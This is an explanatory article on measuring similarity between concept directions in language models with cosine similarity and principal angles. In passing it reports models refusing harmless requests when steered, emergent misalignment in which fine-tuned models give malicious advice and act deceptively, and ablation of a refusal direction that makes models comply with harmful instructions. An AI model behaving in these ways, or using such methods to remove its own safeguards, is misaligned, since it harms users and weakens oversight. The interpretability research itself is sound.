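# Comparing concept directions in language models with cosine similarity and principal angles

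## What is a concept direction, and how is one found?

A concept direction is a vector in the space of a language model's internal activations that researchers take to represent a concept or a behaviour, such as refusing a request, writing toxic text or playing a malicious character. They usually find it by comparing the model's activations on examples that have the concept with its activations on examples that lack it. A small angle between two such vectors suggests that the concepts have something in common inside the model, and an angle near 90 degrees suggests that they do not. The reliability of either inference depends a good deal on how researchers obtained the directions.

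### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each revise these vectors. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation. The two main components of a layer are attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that processes each token separately.

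Neither component overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the activation of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, so that

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

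This running sum is called the residual stream, an idea that a Bau Lab course page credits to a post by the AI company Anthropic. The stream begins as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token, and after the last layer the model converts it into a probability for every possible next token. Every layer reads from the stream and adds to it, so later layers can read what earlier ones added.

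The residual stream has the same number of coordinates at every layer, and this number is the model's width, $d$. GPT-2 medium, which Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, has 24 layers and a width of 1,024. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) compares two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a width of 3,584, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a width of 4,096. A concept direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is therefore a vector with 4,096 coordinates.

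### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that a concept corresponds to a direction goes back to word vectors. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was roughly the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman", which suggests that a single gender vector separates the words in each pair. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the current form of the hypothesis, that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space, to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. The survey counts two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

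*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) states the hypothesis more exactly: an activation is a sum of a few direction vectors, one for each feature present in the input, drawn from a large set of nearly perpendicular vectors. Because only a few features are present at once and their directions barely interfere, a model can represent far more features than it has coordinates, which researchers call superposition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) notes that the hypothesis contains two claims: that the model stores features linearly, and that a linear operation can read them back out. Even if both hold, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

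The strong version of the hypothesis, that models represent all features as directions, has clear counterexamples. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes more than one dimension. The weak version, that some features are directions, has plenty of support and is hard to refute, because finding a direction for one feature in one model doesn't guarantee finding one for the next. The result can also depend heavily on how the feature is defined. In one case from the survey, researchers tried to read the board position from the activations of a model trained on records of Othello games. Linear classifiers reached 62–75% accuracy when they looked for black and white pieces, and 99% when they looked for "my" pieces and "your" pieces. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation has a definite meaning only for a particular model, location,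 feature definition and dataset. "The refusal direction" is likewise shorthand for a direction found in one model, at one layer, from one collection of prompts.

### Steering and ablation

A direction may track a concept without the model making any use of it. To find out, researchers change the activations and watch the output. Steering adds a multiple of the direction $v$ while the model runs:

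$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha v.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the activations the other way. Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction. With $\hat{v}$ for $v$ rescaled to length one,

$$x \leftarrow x - \hat{v}\hat{v}^{\top}x.$$

Arditi and colleagues applied both operations to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction that, when ablated at every layer and token, made the model comply with harmful instructions it normally refused. Adding the same direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that the information could be dangerous. Results like these are the main reason for treating a direction as a way to control behaviour. The control is crude, though, and adding too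 large a multiple of a direction makes the output incoherent. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, therefore adjusted the strength for each direction so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

### Ways of extracting a direction

The simplest method is the difference in means. Let $P$ be a set of examples with the concept, $N$ a set without it, and $h(x)$ the activation on example $x$ at a chosen layer and token position. Then

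$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x).$$

This method needs no training and little data, but it requires choosing a layer and a token. Arditi and colleagues used 128 instructions of each type. They computed a candidate vector for every layer and for every token of the fixed template that follows the user's instruction, and kept the one that best removed and induced refusal on held-out prompts while changing little else. The method's weakness is that the vector includes anything that differs on average between the two sets, such as topic and style.

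A probe is a linear classifier that learns to tell the two sets apart from their activations. In the common logistic form,

$$P(\text{concept} \mid h) = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training chooses the weight vector $w$ and the offset $b$. The weight vector then serves as the direction. It is in general a different vector from the difference in means, and so makes different angles with other directions. Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), show that with unlimited data, and the same spread of activations in both classes, $w$ points along $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu^{+}-\mu^{-})$. Here $\mu^{+}$ and $\mu^{-}$ are the two class means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix that describes the spread within the classes. The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ tilts the vector away from unrelated features that would confuse the classification.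 That is good for accuracy and can be bad for steering. In LLaMA-2-13B, the authors extracted a truth direction from statements about cities and used it to make the model treat false statements about Spanish words as true. The difference in means took the model's verdict 77% of the way to the one it gave on true statements, and the logistic probe only 13%, although the two classified such statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model the gap nearly closed, at 58% against 55%.

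Probes for a numerical quantity $f$ have a related problem. They minimise $\sum_j (w^{\top}h_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$, where the second term, the regularisation, penalises large weights. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) show in *Pretty Linear Liars* that with $\lambda = 0$ the probe puts large weights on directions in which the activations hardly vary, where a chance correlation with $f$ is enough to produce a large weight. They fitted probes for people's birth years to Llama-2-7B, then swapped the component along each probe's direction between two people's activations to see whether the predicted decade changed accordingly. The unregularised probe read birth years most accurately, but swapping along its direction left an error of 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A well-chosen penalty reduced the error to 7.1. A probe's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the model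 uses the probe's direction.

Gradient-based optimisation can also find a direction, by searching for a vector that has a chosen effect on the model's behaviour. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) start with a random vector and adjust it step by step to lower a three-part loss, keeping the model's weights fixed. Ablating the vector should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it should leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. The third part limits side effects. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the difference in means lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthful answering, from 55.8 to 47.8, while ablating the optimised vector lowered it to 51.4. A direction found this way has a causal effect by construction, but it may not be the only direction for refusal,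 because more than one vector can satisfy the loss.

Singular value decomposition can extract several directions at once when the examples come in matched pairs. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, subtract the activation on each non-toxic sentence from that on its toxic partner and stack the differences as the rows of a matrix. They then remove from each row the component along the average non-toxic activation, which mostly reflects common words. The decomposition gives perpendicular directions, called singular vectors, ordered by how much of the differences each accounts for. The top few span a toxic subspace, though how many to keep is a matter of judgement. With 500 samples and GPT-2, the first two singular vectors corresponded to swear words and insults, and the third and fourth to general subjects such as politics.

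A sparse autoencoder can find directions without labelled examples. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a very large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, or feature, has a decoder vector that serves as the direction, and the researcher has to work out afterwards what it represents. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o. They looked for features that became more active after the model was trained on bad advice, took the top 1,000, and steered the model with each in turn. Ten features had the strongest control over misaligned behaviour, and the most effective was one they named the "toxic persona". Adding its vector made the original model give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the models trained on bad advice.

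### What each direction contrasts

To find a refusal direction, researchers contrast harmful and harmless instructions. Because the contrast is in the requests rather than the replies, the vector may represent the harmfulness of the prompt as well as the tendency to refuse. Arditi and colleagues selected candidates by their effect on refusal, which reduces this ambiguity but doesn't remove it.

Researchers find a persona vector by contrasting a model instructed to show a trait with the same model instructed to show the opposite. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a pipeline that needs only a plain-language description of the trait. Zhong and Li wrote eight instructions for the trait and eight for its opposite, combined each with 15 questions, and kept the cases where GPT-4o judged the response coherent and in character.

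Researchers find toxicity directions by contrasting toxic with non-toxic text. Lee and colleagues trained a probe on 561,808 online comments and used its weights as the direction. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. Uppaal and colleagues instead used matched toxic and non-toxic sentences. There may be no single toxicity direction, since *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) identifies several distinct ones across the layers of GPT-2.

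A misalignment direction is the difference between a model's activations on misaligned and aligned responses to the same questions. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) average the activations over the tokens of each response, take the difference within each of 50 response pairs, and average these differences. They warn that this direction may also encode the content or style of the responses.

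Most work on misalignment directions concerns emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that appears after developers fine-tune a model (train it further) on narrow harmful data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that the models they fine-tuned to write insecure code gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on unrelated matters, while models fine-tuned on secure code did not. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. Wang and colleagues have since produced emergent misalignment with wrong advice on subjects including health, law and car maintenance. It differs from a loss of refusal, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes its cause as contested, with candidates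 including a latent persona that fine-tuning strengthens, the intent that the data imply, and properties of the training process.

### What people hope an angle will tell them

Researchers hope that comparing directions can show whether two concepts are the same mechanism. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that some fine-tuned models give harmful answers while identifying themselves as aligned. The directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment were nearly perpendicular, and they took this as a sign that the models encode the two independently. The question also arises within one concept. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from 11 sets of refusal prompts that different types of refusal do not reduce to one direction, though they share a substantial common component.

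Researchers also hope to learn whether fine-tuning builds something new or reuses what the model already had. If fine-tuning changes the model along a direction that already existed, a developer could monitor or block that direction in advance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this idea with interventions. Keeping such a subspace out of the activations during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. A direction shared by many fine-tunes would be even more useful, since one correction might work for all of them, but *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) disputes that the direction is general.

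The most practical reason to compare concept directions is the hope of predicting side effects, such as whether suppressing toxicity will also weaken refusal. Adding $\alpha v$ to an activation changes its component along another unit direction $u$ by $\alpha\,u^{\top}v$, which is zero when the two directions are perpendicular. However, this holds only at the point of intervention. The later layers are not linear, and Wollschläger and colleagues found that perpendicular directions can still influence one another once the altered activation passes through those layers.

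## What do cosine similarity and principal angles compute?

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors. Principal angles do the same for two subspaces, which researchers compare when a concept takes up several directions in activation space.

### Cosine similarity

For two vectors $a$ and $c$ with $d$ coordinates each, the cosine similarity is the inner product divided by the product of the lengths:

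$$\cos\theta = \frac{a^{\top}c}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert} = \frac{\sum_i a_i c_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}}.$$

For $a = (4, 3)$ and $c = (4, -3)$, the inner product is $16 - 9 = 7$ and each vector has length 5, so the cosine is $7/25 = 0.28$ and the angle is about 74 degrees. The calculation is the same in a model of width 4,096, except that the sums have 4,096 terms.

Cosine similarity ignores length because doubling $a$ doubles both the numerator and the denominator. This suits concept directions, since ablation rescales the direction to length one and the strength of steering is chosen separately. But it also discards the length of a difference in means, which is the distance between the average activations of the two sets of examples. As a result, a direction that separates its two sets widely and one that barely separates them can have the same cosine with a third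 direction.

The sign of the cosine shows whether the vectors point the same way. If it is negative, adding one vector moves the activation backwards along the other. For a difference in means, swapping which set is subtracted from the other flips the sign of every cosine that involves the direction. For singular vectors the sign is arbitrary, because software may return either $v$ or $-v$. Ablation gives the same result for both, but steering with $-v$ does the opposite of steering with $v$. Comparing directions for steering therefore requires fixing the orientation of each one, such as toward "more toxic".

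A cosine is easier to interpret once squared. Split $a$ into a part along $c$ and a part perpendicular to it. The part along $c$ has length $\lVert a\rVert\,|\cos\theta|$, and by Pythagoras's theorem

$$\lVert a\rVert^2 = \lVert a\rVert^2\cos^2\theta + \lVert a\rVert^2\sin^2\theta.$$

The squared cosine is thus the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other. In the example, the part of $a$ along $c$ has length 1.4, so its squared length is 1.96 out of a total of 25, or 8%, and the other 92% is perpendicular to $c$. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to a share of 25%, and the share reaches half only at a cosine of 0.71.

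The unsquared cosine is the right measure of steering's side effects. If the cosine between $a$ and $c$ is 0.28, a step of length 10 along $c$ moves the activation by 2.8 along $a$. The two directions can therefore interfere noticeably even though only 8% of the squared length of $c$ lies along $a$.

### Two directions that both resemble a third

Now add the vector $b = (1, 0)$. Its cosine with $a$ is $4/5 = 0.8$, and so is its cosine with $c$. Both resemble $b$ closely, yet their cosine with each other is only 0.28. In general, if $a$ and $b$ have cosine $x$, and $b$ and $c$ have cosine $y$, the only guarantee is that

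$$xy - \sqrt{1-x^2}\sqrt{1-y^2} \;\le\; \cos(a,c) \;\le\; xy + \sqrt{1-x^2}\sqrt{1-y^2}.$$

For $x = y = 0.8$ the limits are $0.64 - 0.36 = 0.28$ and $0.64 + 0.36 = 1$. If both cosines are 0.7, the lower limit falls just below zero, and $a$ and $c$ may be perpendicular. So if a misalignment direction resembles a persona direction, and the persona direction resembles a refusal direction, we can't conclude that the misalignment direction resembles the refusal direction without computing the cosine between them.

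Comparing directions with their own average can also mislead, because each direction contributes to the average. In the example, $b$ resembles both $a$ and $c$ because it points along $a + c$. Two unit vectors with cosine $\rho$ each have cosine $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ with their mean, which is 0.71 even when they are perpendicular. For ten mutually perpendicular unit vectors, the cosine is $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32. Directions from several fine-tuned models can therefore all look similar to a "shared" direction computed as their average. Comparing each one with the average of the others removes this effect.

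### Principal angles between subspaces

A subspace consists of all the vectors one can make by scaling and adding a given set of vectors. One vector gives a line through the origin, and two vectors that point along different lines give a plane. An example from the study of concepts is the toxic subspace that Uppaal and colleagues extracted with a singular value decomposition. *Blade Products and the Angle Bivector of Subspaces* (2019) notes that in high dimensions no single angle fully describes how two subspaces lie relative to each other. A full description takes a list of angles, and the French mathematician Camille Jordan introduced one in 1875, according to *Angles between subspaces and their tangents* (Zhu and Knyazev, 2012).

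The definition is recursive. Let $U$ and $V$ be subspaces with $m$ and $n$ dimensions. Find the unit vector $u_1$ in $U$ and the unit vector $v_1$ in $V$ that have the largest possible cosine. The angle between them is the first principal angle, $\theta_1$. Then look for the best pair again, but only among vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, and continue until the smaller subspace has no dimensions left:

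$$\cos\theta_i = \max_{u \in U,\; v \in V} u^{\top}v \quad\text{with}\quad \lVert u\rVert = \lVert v\rVert = 1,\quad u^{\top}u_j = v^{\top}v_j = 0 \;\text{ for } j < i.$$

This gives $\min(m, n)$ angles in increasing order. None exceeds 90 degrees, because a subspace that contains $v$ also contains $-v$, and the maximum cosine is taken over both. Principal angles therefore don't distinguish a direction from its opposite.

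Each dimension the subspaces share adds an angle of zero to the list, and the subspaces are perpendicular exactly when every angle is 90 degrees. The angles are unique, but more than one set of vectors can produce them, as Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) point out in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*. If two subspaces share a plane, for instance, any perpendicular pair of vectors in that plane can serve as the first two principal vectors, so it would be a mistake to read meaning into any one of them.

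### Computing the angles

Nobody has to carry out the search. Björck and Golub (1973), in *Numerical methods for computing angles between linear subspaces*, gave a method that replaces it with standard matrix operations:

1. Put the vectors that span each subspace into the columns of a matrix.
2. Convert each set of columns to an orthonormal basis, meaning perpendicular vectors of length one that span the same subspace. A QR factorisation does this. Call the results $A$, with $m$ columns, and $B$, with $n$ columns.
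3. Compute $M = A^{\top}B$, the $m \times n$ table of cosines between the basis vectors.
4. Find the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ of $M$. These are the cosines of the principal angles.
5. Take arccosines to get the angles.

*Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026) gives a short derivation of step 4. Any unit vector in $U$ has the form $Ap$, and any unit vector in $V$ the form $Bq$, where $p$ and $q$ are themselves unit vectors of coefficients. Their cosine is

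$$(Ap)^{\top}(Bq) = p^{\top}Mq,$$

and the largest value this can take is, by a standard property of the decomposition, the largest singular value of $M$. Restricting the search to what is perpendicular to the first pair gives the next singular value, and so on. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the corresponding singular vectors, then $Ap_i$ and $Bq_i$ are the principal vectors in activation space. A researcher can steer with these to see what the two subspaces have in common.

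The matrix $M$ is small even when the model is wide. For two 16-dimensional subspaces, it has 256 entries. For two single directions, it has one entry, the ordinary cosine, and the principal angle is the arccosine of its absolute value.

Step 2 is essential. If each subspace comes from two nearly parallel toxicity vectors, skipping the conversion to an orthonormal basis means that $M$ includes their shared direction twice. Its largest singular value can then approach 2, although a cosine cannot exceed 1. Even with step 2, small errors in nearly parallel vectors can change the angles substantially. Björck and Golub showed that the sensitivity of the angles to errors in the input is essentially the larger of the two matrices' condition numbers, where a condition number is the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. For two unit vectors with cosine 0.99, this ratio is about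 14. The component of the second vector perpendicular to the first has length only 0.14, so an error of the same length, perpendicular to the plane of the two vectors, turns the second basis vector by 45 degrees.

Very small angles need another method, because a cosine hardly changes near zero. For a small angle in radians, $\cos\theta \approx 1 - \theta^2/2$, so an angle of $10^{-8}$ lowers the cosine by $5 \times 10^{-17}$, which is too little for standard double-precision arithmetic to register. *Investigating Hamiltonian Dynamics by the Method of Covariant Lyapunov Vectors* (2025) reports exactly this: the computed cosines of angles below about $10^{-8}$ were typically all equal. Sines don't have the problem, since $\sin\theta \approx \theta$ near zero. To get them, remove from $B$ everything that lies in the other subspace and take the singular values of what remains:

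$$\sin\theta_i \;\text{ are the singular values of }\; (I - AA^{\top})B, \qquad n \le m.$$

*Improved Analysis of the Accelerated Noisy Power Method* (2026) proves an equivalent formula for the largest angle. Sines lose accuracy near 90 degrees and cosines lose accuracy near 0, so *Principal Angles Between Subspaces in an A-Based Scalar Product*, a talk based on a 2002 paper by Knyazev and Argentati, combines the two to get accurate results for all angles. The scientific computing library SciPy implements this combined method, and Knyazev's own program, *subspacea*, is available for MATLAB.

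Estimated concept directions are never accurate to $10^{-8}$, so this rarely matters in double precision. It can matter in the 16-bit formats that language models often run in. For example, bfloat16 keeps only eight significant binary digits, so a cosine stored in it rounds to 1 for any angle under about 3.6 degrees. Converting the vectors to a more precise format before comparing them avoids this.

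### Two examples with planes

Take the plane spanned by $e_1 = (1,0,0)$ and $e_2 = (0,1,0)$. Hold the line along $e_1$ fixed and tilt the plane around it by 60 degrees. The tilted plane has the orthonormal basis $e_1$ and $(0, 0.5, 0.87)$, so

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values are 1 and 0.5, so the principal angles are 0 and 60 degrees. The first angle is 0 because the planes share a line, and the second is the tilt between them. The overlap score, the mean of the squared cosines, is $(1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625$.

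The second example uses the same plane twice, with different bases. Let one basis be $e_1$ and $e_2$, and the other $(e_1 + e_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(e_1 - e_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Then

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.71 & 0.71 \\ 0.71 & -0.71 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two planes are identical, so both singular values are 1 and both principal angles are zero. Yet no pair of basis vectors is closer than 45 degrees, and the four cosines average 0.35. With more dimensions, the pairwise cosines can all be closer to zero. For example, two orthonormal bases of the same 16-dimensional subspace can have pairwise cosines that are all plus or minus 0.25. Someone who extracted 16 toxicity directions with each of two methods and compared them pair by pair could conclude that the two sets had little in common, even though they spanned the same subspace.

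The overlap score survives the change of basis because it equals the sum of all the squared entries of $M$ divided by the smaller dimension:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i = \frac{1}{k}\lVert A^{\top}B\rVert_F^2, \qquad k = \min(m,n).$$

In the second example this is $4 \times 0.5 / 2 = 1$. The formula doesn't require a singular value decomposition, as long as the bases are orthonormal. It also extends the squared cosine of two vectors to subspaces. For a random unit vector in the smaller subspace, the overlap score is the average share of its squared length that lies in the other subspace.

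### Summaries of the list

Most papers reduce the list of angles to one summary number, though not always the same one. The table shows four such summaries for three cases: the tilted planes, two 16-dimensional subspaces that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular, and two 16-dimensional subspaces whose principal angles all have a cosine of 0.25.

| Summary | Tilted planes | One shared direction of 16 | All 16 cosines 0.25 |
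|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the smallest angle | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Mean cosine | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Mean squared cosine (overlap score) | 0.625 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Cosine of the largest angle | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

According to *Nonlinear compressive reduced basis approximation* (2026), the smallest angle measures the closest alignment between the subspaces and the largest measures the worst misalignment. In *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, Ratzon and Barak (2025) trained small networks to predict what an agent would observe after moving through its environment. They used the cosine of the smallest angle to test whether a network represented two separate environments in a common way. This cosine is useful for checking whether the subspaces share anything at all, but because one common direction is enough to bring it to 1, it doesn't measure how well the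 rest of the subspaces align.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used the mean cosine to compare the subspaces involved when Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. For months, weekdays, hours and plain addition separately, they searched for a subspace of the activations that carried the answer, so that swapping the component in that subspace between two prompts swapped the model's answers. The answer subspaces for different tasks overlapped most around layers 16 to 20, where they overlapped far more than random subspaces did. The angles alone would only suggest a common mechanism, but the researchers also moved activations from one task to another. Transplanting the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February", the fourteenth month counting from January.

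Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) used the mean squared cosine in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*. They extracted directions for relations in five domains, including family trees, metro maps and the layout of objects in space. The subspaces for different domains were largely separate, but the directions for spatial layout overlapped markedly with the direction for the order of numerical variables.

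The overlap score squares the cosines, so weak alignments count for less than they do in the mean cosine. A pair of subspaces whose cosines are all 0.25 has a mean cosine of 0.25 but an overlap score of 0.06, so values from papers that use different summaries are not comparable. Very different arrangements can also have the same overlap score, as in the table's last two columns. Publishing the whole list of cosines, which is usually short, avoids both problems.

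The difference between such arrangements can have practical consequences. Evron and colleagues fitted a linear model to one task and then to another, and worked out how much error on the earlier task the later one could bring back. The worst case depends on the principal angles between the tasks' input data through

$$\max_i \;\cos^2\theta_i\,(1 - \cos^2\theta_i),$$

which is zero at 0 and 90 degrees and greatest at 45. Two planes with cosines 1 and 0 have an overlap score of 0.5, and so do two planes with both cosines 0.71. In one case the model forgets nothing, whatever the labels, and in the other it can forget as much as two tasks ever allow after a single pass.

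The overlap score can fail as a predictor for other reasons too. *JIVEAdapter* (Abdali and Cameron, 2026) compared the subspaces of tasks' training gradients to decide which earlier task's adapter (a small trained addition to a model's weights) to reuse for a new task. The best matches had overlap scores near 0.2 both in a mixed pool of language tasks and in a pool of five text genres for one task. Reuse worked about as well as training a new adapter for the genres, with average scores of 89.33 and 89.36, but much worse for the mixed tasks, with 70.62 against 81.82. Abdali and Cameron attribute the difference to how much of the new task was already covered by a separate component common to all tasks.

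### A small subspace inside a larger one

Suppose a toxicity direction lies entirely inside a 16-dimensional persona subspace. The only principal angle is zero, so every summary in the table equals 1, even though the persona subspace has 15 other dimensions orthogonal to the toxicity direction. As Feucht and colleagues note, a value of 1 means either that the subspaces are identical or that the larger contains the smaller. Readers can tell which only if the dimensions are reported with the score. Dividing the sum of squared cosines by the larger dimension instead of the smaller would give $1/16$, or 0.06, and would reach 1 only for identical subspaces.

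The overlap that Diego-Simón and colleagues found between spatial layout and numerical order is an example of this. Numerical order involves one relation (greater or less than) and so has one direction, while layout involves two (left or right, and above or below) and so spans a plane. The overlap score is the share of the order direction's squared length that lies in the layout plane. It can't show that the model treats the two domains alike, because the plane could also contain a relation with no counterpart in numerical order.

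For a single vector $v$ and a subspace with orthonormal basis vectors $b_1, \dots, b_n$, the cosine of the principal angle is the length of the vector's projection onto the subspace relative to its full length:

$$\frac{\lVert BB^{\top}v\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert} = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\cos^2(v, b_j)}.$$

A vector can lie entirely inside a subspace even if its cosine with each basis vector is small. If a vector has a cosine of 0.25 with each of 16 basis vectors, the sum under the square root is $16 \times 0.0625 = 1$, so the vector lies wholly inside the subspace, although each basis vector accounts for only about 6% of its squared length. Feucht and colleagues used this measure for directions that track a sum through repeating cycles, such as whether it is odd or even and what its last digit is. Nearly all of these directions were perpendicular to one another, yet they overlapped substantially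 with the answer subspaces. Likewise, two refusal directions with a cosine of zero may both belong to one refusal subspace.

### The choice of rank

The researcher usually chooses the number of dimensions in a subspace, called its rank, and this choice can change the result completely. In the example of the tilted planes, suppose the extraction method orders the directions in each plane by importance and the researcher keeps only the top one. If the shared line comes first in both planes, the overlap score is 1. If the tilted direction comes first in both, the score is 0.25. If the shared line comes first in one plane and the tilted direction comes first in the other, the score is 0. Keeping both directions gives 0.625 in every case.

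Adding a direction to either subspace can never increase the smallest angle, so the cosine that Ratzon and Barak report never falls as the rank grows. The overlap score can't fall either if only the larger subspace grows. If both grow, the score can rise or fall at first, but it must reach 1 once they fill the whole space. It stops being informative well before that. For example, removing either of two perpendicular 16-dimensional subspaces from a space of width 4,096 leaves 4,080 dimensions. The two remainders share 4,064 of these, so their overlap score is 0.996. The values expected by chance also rise with the rank, so a score needs a baseline for subspaces of the same size.

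Researchers set the rank in several ways. Ratzon and Barak kept enough principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, to account for a fixed share of the variance, such as 95%, so the rank depended on the data. Feucht and colleagues tried every rank up to 8 for months and weekdays, and up to 16 for hours and addition, and kept the one that worked best when they swapped activations. That was usually the largest they had tried, so the limit of the search largely determined the rank. Diego-Simón and colleagues varied the rank of their probes from 2 to 1,024 and found that about 32 dimensions were enough for most of the performance. To compare domains, they used one dimension for each relation, which is a more principled choice.

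Another option is a numerical threshold. Intel (2025), in a recipe for its mathematical software library, uses one during the QR factorisation to decide how many of the input vectors are independent. Noise makes estimated directions at least slightly independent of one another, so a threshold near machine precision will keep dimensions that are almost entirely noise.

Principal angles give each dimension equal weight, whatever the rank. Suppose that 95% of the squared length of a concept's activation differences lies along one direction and 5% along another, and that a second concept's plane contains the main direction but is perpendicular to the minor one. The overlap score is 0.5, even though 95% of the squared length lies in the second plane. Abdali and Cameron report a measure that accounts for size by dividing the length of an update's projection onto a subspace by the length of the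 whole update. A weighted measure like this is better when the dimensions differ greatly in importance, though its value depends on which concept one projects onto the other.

### Cones and the loss of sign

Sometimes only positive combinations of directions have the effect of interest. If adding either $r_1$ or $r_2$ makes a model refuse, adding some of each may do so too, but adding $-r_1$ may make the model comply. The set of all combinations with non-negative coefficients is a cone, and Wollschläger and colleagues describe refusal using cones. Treating a cone as a subspace adds combinations with negative coefficients, some of which may have the opposite effect.

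The resulting error can be maximal. The cone of non-negative combinations of $e_1$ and $e_2$ fills a quarter of a plane, and the cone of $-e_1$ and $-e_2$ fills the opposite quarter. Both cones span the same plane, so the principal angles are zero and the overlap score is 1, but no vector in one cone has a positive cosine with any vector in the other. If one cone induced refusal and the other suppressed it, principal angles would not distinguish them.

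Orlitzky (2020), in *When a maximal angle among cones is nonobtuse*, traces the theory of angles between cones to 2005 work by Iusem and Seeger on a single cone, which Seeger and Sossa extended to two cones in 2016. Subspaces are a special case of this theory. Cones in general are harder because the coefficients $p$ and $q$ in $p^{\top}Mq$ cannot be negative, so the singular values of $M$ no longer solve the problem. Comparing only each cone's generating vectors isn't enough. The vector $e_1 + e_2$ lies inside the cone of $e_1$ and $e_2$, at an angle of zero, yet it is 45 degrees from both generators. Orlitzky notes that the largest angle between two cones need not occur at their generators either. A simple safeguard is to report the signed cosines between the generators alongside the principal angles, since a table of mostly negative entries would reveal a case like the opposite quarters.

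## How large a value could chance alone produce?

Two unrelated directions still have a cosine slightly above or below zero. To tell whether a measured cosine is large, researchers compare it with a null, the spread of values that unrelated directions would produce. The simplest choice is the uniform null, in which every direction in activation space is equally likely, but it is usually much too narrow for language models.

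### Two random directions

Suppose $u$ and $v$ are independent unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, each equally likely to point anywhere. Rotating the coordinates changes no angles, so we can let $v$ lie along the first axis. The cosine is then $u_1$, the first coordinate of $u$. Its mean is zero because $u$ and $-u$ are equally likely. The $d$ squared coordinates of $u$ add up to 1 and all have the same expected value, so

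$$\mathbb{E}[u_1^2] = \frac{1}{d}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

The cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.0167 at width 3,584, 0.0156 at 4,096 and 0.0140 at 5,120. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, show that the density of the angle $\theta$ between them is proportional to $(\sin\theta)^{d-2}$, where $d$ is the width. Even in five dimensions, this density is close to a normal curve centered at 90 degrees. At width 4,096, 95% of random pairs have a cosine between -0.031 and 0.031, which puts them within 1.8 degrees of perpendicular.

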